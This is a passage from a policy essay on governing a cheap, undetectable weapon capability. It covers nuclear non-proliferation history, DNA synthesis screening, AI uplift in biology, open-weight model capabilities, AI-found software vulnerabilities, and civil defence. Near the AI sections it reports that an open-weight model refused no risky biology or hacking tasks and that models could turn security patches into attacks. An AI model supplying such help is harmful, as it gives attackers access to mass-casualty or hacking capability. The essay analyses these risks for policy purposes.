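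Overconfidence also helped to keep the peace, because Americans saw little need to fight for their nuclear monopoly while they expected it to last. One American war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when Americans were more frightened but had already lost the monopoly.

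A preventive war over the capability would be even less promising, because the attacker wouldn't know whom to bomb and could only be sure of keeping its monopoly by killing or controlling everyone else.

Trying to win a monopoly may also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that advanced AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, so governments should guard AI chips and models much as they guard nuclear material. But they advise the United States against a crash programme to gain sole control of superintelligent AI. They expect rivals would sabotage the project, or even bomb its data centres, rather than let it succeed. That threat is believable because large data centres are easy to find, but it would not deter someone who could monopolise the capability in secret.

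### A cartel of great powers

After the Baruch Plan failed, the nuclear powers settled for the less ambitious Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five countries as nuclear powers. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate on disarmament.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is both a bargain that benefits everyone and a cartel that keeps the weak disarmed. Others see it as one or the other. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to force some countries to comply, but they could do this only because most countries complied willingly. Many of these countries did so partly because they expected the superpowers to stop their neighbours from getting the bomb too.

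The superpowers had learned that the spread of nuclear weapons weakened their alliances. France became more independent of NATO, and China broke with Moscow. The superpowers colluded to limit further spread, partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly so that neither could take advantage of the other's restraint.

*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) presents several historians' views of this theory. Leopoldo Nuti thinks it neglects the wider Cold War. He argues that the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other and because Moscow especially feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. Hal Brands is more favourable, and points out that few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. But he notes that enforcement had limits. The United States objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme, then set the issue aside when it needed Pakistan's help for other reasons.

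On this theory, a cartel would struggle to control the capability because the great powers would have to coerce everyone who didn't comply willingly. If five of 190 countries refused, they would have to coerce only those five, but if half refused, they would have to coerce 95, which is probably more than they could manage. When individuals can acquire the weapon, even very high compliance leaves too many people to coerce. If 99.99 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people complied willingly, 830,000 would not, and the great powers wouldn't know who they were.

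The nuclear cartel may be weakening. *Durable institution under fire* suggests that the treaty may have succeeded because one or two great powers dominated the world at the time. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that an arms race between the United States, Russia and China could end this period. Three great powers have three relationships to maintain, where two have only one, and each of the three has to worry that the other two will make a deal at its expense.

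### Too early or too late

The best time to create an authority is before the capability spreads, when the authority could still restrict the dangerous knowledge to a few people. But governments would then have to surrender power because of a danger that might never materialize. They might agree at once after a few cities had been destroyed, but by then the capability might have spread everywhere.

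Bostrom doubts that a clear danger would be enough to make countries agree on controls, even if there were time. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that a nuclear war could destroy them. Getting rid of most of their weapons would have greatly reduced the risk and saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Negotiations are slow, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. With a new weapon, controls might have to be in place very soon after the first clear warning, or even before it if governments can't explain the danger without telling people how to cause it.

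During the four years of the American nuclear monopoly, conditions for central control were about as good as they could be. Only one country had the weapon, its raw material was scarce, and the destruction of two cities had shown what the weapon could do. The main negotiations still failed after half a year.

Once the capability has spread, the authority becomes a target. Suppose there are 10,000 secret holders, and 99 per cent of them surrender the capability when the authority tells them to. If each of the remaining 100 has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking the authority in a given year, an attack that year is more likely than not. The authority can't find these holders, although anyone can find its offices and leaders. Its position is therefore worse than that of a world government in Kaplan's unit veto system, where a small state could destroy the government but would have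 to expect retaliation.

The holders also have little reason to obey, because the authority can't protect those who surrender the capability from those who secretly keep it.

Bostrom therefore recommends using times of relative peace to build better ways of settling international disputes, before anyone knows what the next dangerous weapon will be. He also mentions a faster route, in which one superpower becomes dominant enough to impose controls on everyone else in an emergency. This would avoid the long negotiations, but other countries would have good reason to resist a superpower nearing that position, whatever it promised to do with its power.

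### Who would restrain the authority

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", as protection against the authority's own failure. If the system broke down, or if one country tried to take it over, the others could seize the plants on their own territory, so nobody would have a monopoly. But this safeguard also meant that a breakdown could leave the world with several new nuclear powers in about a year.

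An authority that holds the capability is much harder to restrain. It could kill its opponents and blame terrorists, and nobody could prove otherwise. The weapon would also do little to help it enforce the rules, because it wouldn't know whom to hit after an anonymous attack. So although Bostrom suggests that a world authority might keep nuclear weapons in reserve, an authority over this capability should probably not keep the weapon it controls. Its staff would still need to know enough about the weapon to recognise it, and any of them could misuse that knowledge.

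Caplan's fear of a world government that never loses power applies here even if the authority is unarmed. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. He had no data to calculate these figures from, but they show how much of his worry comes from political unification.

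Bostrom similarly calls a world government a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, people might never get the chance to see that another system worked better. Even a small yearly risk of permanent capture becomes large over time. A 0.1 per cent chance each year adds up to about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years.

One reply is that the authority could have limited powers. Bostrom points out that his argument supports only the power to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, such as wars between great powers and races to build weapons of mass destruction. The authority would not need to run schools or set taxes. He does not say whether even this limited power would be worth the risk.

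The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the body Baruch proposed. It inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them, and it can't punish anyone. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) compares the Baruch Plan with today's debate about superintelligent AI and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. Governments have agreed to partial enforcement more readily for nuclear weapons. But it leaves some holders of the capability unconstrained, and one may be enough to cause a disaster.

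An authority with a narrow purpose may need very broad power. To stop a great power from making one kind of weapon, it must be able to defeat that state, and an organisation that can do that can do many other things. Written limits on its purpose would help only if somebody could enforce them.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are in danger both when nobody can restrain their neighbours and when nobody can restrain their government. He proposes that states restrain one another, as an alternative to both complete independence and a world ruler. One of his models is the American union before the Civil War, in which the states gave up some independence but kept their own militias, so the central government couldn't easily coerce them. He thinks nuclear powers could likewise bind each other through arms control.

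Such a system is safer than a world government because, if it breaks down, independent states remain and can try again. The American example also shows that the breakdown can be violent, since some 700,000 people died in the Civil War. More importantly, the American states knew roughly how many soldiers their neighbours had, whereas governments bound together in Deudney's way could not know which of them had secretly acquired the capability.

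## Limiting access to the capability and the damage it does

Governments can also try to make the weapon harder to get, easier to block or less destructive, so that its holders' motives matter less. Strictly, a weapon that lost one of the four properties would no longer be the capability, so these measures are best seen as ways to stop a new technology from acquiring all four.

### Controlling a scarce input

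When a weapon needs a rare ingredient, guarding that ingredient makes the weapon harder to get. It also makes preparation easier to detect, because anyone who wants the ingredient has to steal it, buy it or build a plant to make it.

Nuclear material is the case where limiting access has worked. The world has about 1,800 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, so guards who kept 99.99 per cent of it safe would still lose 180 kilograms, enough for several bombs. Yet no private group is known to have obtained enough for one. Governments have also reduced the number of places to guard. The number of countries holding at least a kilogram of this material fell from more than 50 in the early 1990s to 22 thirty years later. In 1994, for example, the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan.

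This control has lasted because making the material takes large, specialised plants and few civilian industries need it. It has mostly slowed governments rather than stopped them, and Pakistan and North Korea built their own plants. A cheaper way to make the material would weaken the control further. Bostrom therefore wants to discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, and doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would outweigh the danger. Input controls fail completely if the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in the easy nukes scenario.

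Synthetic DNA is an intermediate case. Thousands of laboratories need it, but most order it from a limited number of companies. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should keep making DNA to order, so that people don't own synthesis machines themselves. Many companies already compare orders with a list of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do this for about 80 per cent of the world market. But customers with bad intentions can look for a company that doesn't screen, so this coverage may stop far fewer than 80 per cent of them.

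Screening has been mostly voluntary. In 2024 the American government told the scientists it funds to buy only from companies that screen. A presidential order in May 2025 called for a revised policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening that December, and in early 2026 American senators from both parties introduced a bill to require it.

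The checks also miss some dangerous orders. When MIT researchers, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus, 36 of 38 companies filled them. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that some screening software failed to recognise AI-designed variants of known toxins. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. Benchtop machines may eventually let laboratories make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from companies.

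Even imperfect screening leaves a record of who ordered what, which makes an attacker less anonymous. The DNA itself can also hold clues to who designed it. In a 2020 competition, contestants had to work out which of more than 1,300 laboratories had designed a piece of DNA. The best entry had the right laboratory among its top ten guesses about 95 per cent of the time. But those laboratories had published their designs and weren't trying to hide. The method would be little help in identifying a newcomer, and it couldn't identify someone who used a natural germ.

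### Delaying or withholding knowledge

In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, the principle of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because a defence is most useful if it exists before the weapon.

Suppose a weapon will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in twenty, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year that only the weapon exists. The total risk is 65 per cent. If researchers delay the weapon by three years and finish the defence four years early, the dangerous period shrinks from ten years to three and the risk falls to 27 per cent.

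Bostrom would apply the principle by having scientists avoid work on biological weapons, be cautious about improving DNA synthesis machines, and put more effort into detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes. The principle is harder to apply when nobody can tell where a line of research will lead, and one laboratory's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. If no adequate defence is possible, slowing the weapon's development only postpones the danger, as Bostrom acknowledges.

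Some scientists are trying to limit access to mirror life about a decade before anyone is likely to be able to create it. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to control such bacteria, which could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The group, which included some scientists who had hoped to create mirror cells, recommended that nobody do so unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe.

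Much of the disagreement since then has been about how early to stop. Mirror molecules on their own can't reproduce, and they might make long-lasting medicines because the body is slow to break them down. The biochemist Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules, has argued against halting research on them. But the tools this research produces also make it easier to build a whole mirror cell. Mirror life is still a promising case for delay, because nobody has made it, making it would take many specialists, and few people have a reason to want it.

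Withholding a result that already exists is harder. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of two papers on bird flu experiments. It changed its mind the following March, and both papers appeared in full. *Science* published the main findings of the Microsoft study and left the sensitive data with an independent organisation that vets anyone who asks for it. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, since other people can rediscover what one group keeps secret.

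### Does AI give more people access to biology?

AI could make secrecy less useful by helping untrained people understand what is already public. The best evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

AI models do very well on written tests. In April 2025, researchers at SecureBio and other organisations published a test of practical problems in virology. Expert virologists correctly answered 22 per cent of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 44 per cent of the whole test.

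In laboratory work, however, it is unclear how much AI helps beginners. In the summer of 2025, a randomised trial gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt harmless laboratory tasks requiring skills used in virology. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

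The trial suggests that in mid-2025 beginners lacked practical skill more than information. It doesn't rule out that AI more than doubled their chances, and models have improved a lot since. It also didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skill. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet seem to let small groups threaten the survival of society, but that this might only reflect the technology of the time.

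AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this protects little if anyone can download a similar model that doesn't refuse them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on tests of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that is free to download. It was only a few months behind the leading American models on biology and hacking tasks, and it did not refuse any of the risky ones.

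### How long a head start lasts

If defenders get a new technology before attackers do, they can use the time to prepare, so that attacks are easier to block. Researchers have measured this lead most closely in hacking, by tracking how soon downloadable, or "open-weight", AI models match the best models that companies keep on their own computers.

In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put open models six to seven months behind the most advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the older closed models and $46 or less with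 the open ones.

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use such a lead. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that they could repair their products first. In May, Anthropic reported that it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

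Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. Seven months after the launch, Anthropic's public list of flaws in open-source software contained 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed, according to the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, the list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Some reports were also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports about it did not describe security flaws.

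These numbers understate what the project has achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the list covers only open-source software, so it omits everything that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco have quietly repaired in their own products. But the backlog is real, and AI has not removed it. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or changed how the program worked.

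If the lag stays at six or seven months, a downloadable model as good as the one Glasswing's partners received in April should appear around October or November. AISI warns that it can't tell from its measurements whether open models will match that jump. A lead of about half a year is short compared with the time volunteers need to repair thousands of programs and users need to install the repairs.

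### Why attackers leave most flaws unused

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly disclosed software flaws by 13 November 2026, more than twice the total of about 48,000 for all of 2025, and that AI was the main reason for the increase. The share that attackers are known to have used stayed near 1.4 per cent. If people now have far more ways to attack but use so few of them, that might seem to be evidence of restraint.

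A steady share of exploited flaws isn't good evidence that attackers are holding back, because if the total doubles, the number they exploit doubles too, from about 670 to 1,400 at these rates. Other counts show smaller increases, but they don't suggest restraint either. The American government's list of exploited flaws grew 37 per cent faster than a year earlier, while recorded flaws rose 105 per cent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*), so the monthly rate rose by two thirds.

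The share is also a doubtful measure. One reason the number of recorded flaws has risen is that more organisations are now allowed to record them, so Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks on software, does not calculate the share.

The most likely explanation is that attackers have no use for most flaws. An attacker needs only one way into a system, and a hundred more don't lead to a hundred more attacks. Many flaws are in programs that few people use, or are hard to exploit. Microsoft's October update dealt with 1,415 flaws, and attackers had used one of them. The same seems true of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 per cent.

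Delay probably explains some of it too, because attackers have had little time to use recently recorded flaws. Google's researchers think hackers increasingly use AI to study flaws that already have a fix, since many users are slow to install it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Following the flaws recorded in early 2026 for another year or two could test this explanation. If the share that attackers have used rises well above that of earlier years, the low figure was mostly due to delay.

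Hacking is therefore a poor guide to how many people would use the capability. A hacker with one working method can do all the harm he wants without using the other 98.6 per cent of flaws, and one use of the capability could destroy a city.

### Surviving an attack

Resilience means keeping a society going after an attack, for example with food stores and spare power stations. Dispersal means spreading people and industry out so that one strike destroys less. Both reduce the harm done by attackers, even those who can't be deterred. If each attack kills a million people, it takes about 1,250 attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of humanity. If better preparation cuts the deaths to 300,000 per attack, it takes more than 4,000.

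These measures can also make an attack less likely. Suppose both sides in the earlier two-player example disperse. A surprise attack now achieves less, and its victim loses less. With invented numbers (the first column repeats the earlier ones):

| | Neither side prepares | Both disperse | Both plan evacuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peace** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Successful surprise attack** | 8 | 7 | 8 |
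| **War that both sides start** | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| **Being attacked by surprise** | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Fear needed to justify striking first** | 50% | 75% | 29% |

With dispersal, striking first is the better choice only if an attack seems more than 75 per cent likely, up from 50 per cent without it. Dispersal could also change the mind of a bitter rival for whom attack was the dominant choice. If it cuts the value of a successful strike to him from 12 to 9, peace is better for him as long as he expects the other side to hold back.

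Evacuation plans have the opposite effect in this example. They work only with warning, and the victims of an undetectable weapon get none. But a government that is about to attack knows when to move its own people, so the plans reduce the harm it would suffer in a war it helps to start, but don't protect it from a surprise attack. Shelters have the same problem. Switzerland has enough shelter places for its whole population, but people have to get inside in time. Protection that works all the time, such as dispersed factories or filtered air, is therefore better for both peace and survival.

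Dispersal makes people and companies give up much of what they gain from being close together. It also fails if the weapon's reach grows. In the early 1950s the American government encouraged companies to build new factories some miles away from likely targets, but hydrogen bombs soon made those distances too short. No distance gives much protection against a contagious disease if people keep travelling.

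### The case for defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 for *defensive acceleration*, which means developing protective technology as fast as possible. This approach prioritizes the second half of Bostrom's principle. It is attractive because it requires neither a world authority nor cameras worn by everyone. It also works against attackers who can't be deterred, and much of the technology is useful even if nobody attacks. Clean indoor air, for instance, would also reduce colds and flu.

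General defences are especially valuable because they don't depend on knowing the weapon in advance. The first Covid vaccine to complete large trials won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Several governments now want to be able to produce a vaccine for a new disease in 100 days, but if infections doubled every week, ten cases would still become about 200,000 in that time. Masks and air filters could slow the spread from the first day.

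The main objection is that some attacks may have no affordable defence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rejects defensive acceleration as a way to manage AI because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. It recommends that governments instead build the means to halt dangerous AI development. Software may be an exception, because programmers can rewrite a faulty program, which nobody can do with the human body. Researchers at the network company Cisco also expect the surge in newly found flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code.

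Defence can be worth the money even when the weapon is cheap. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, and protecting a thousand cities against it costs $50 billion a year, 50,000 times as much. If there would otherwise be a 10 per cent chance each year of losing $1 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, so a defence that works is well worth the money. It is no longer worth it if the attacker can easily switch to any of nine other methods, each of which needs its own $50 billion defence, because preventing the same loss then costs $500 billion a year.

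Governments may also fail to buy defences they could afford. Generous and colleagues suggest stockpiling countermeasures around the country, much like traditional civil defence, but note that governments have been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise. The United States distributed about 85 million protective masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had replaced very few of them when Covid arrived in 2020.
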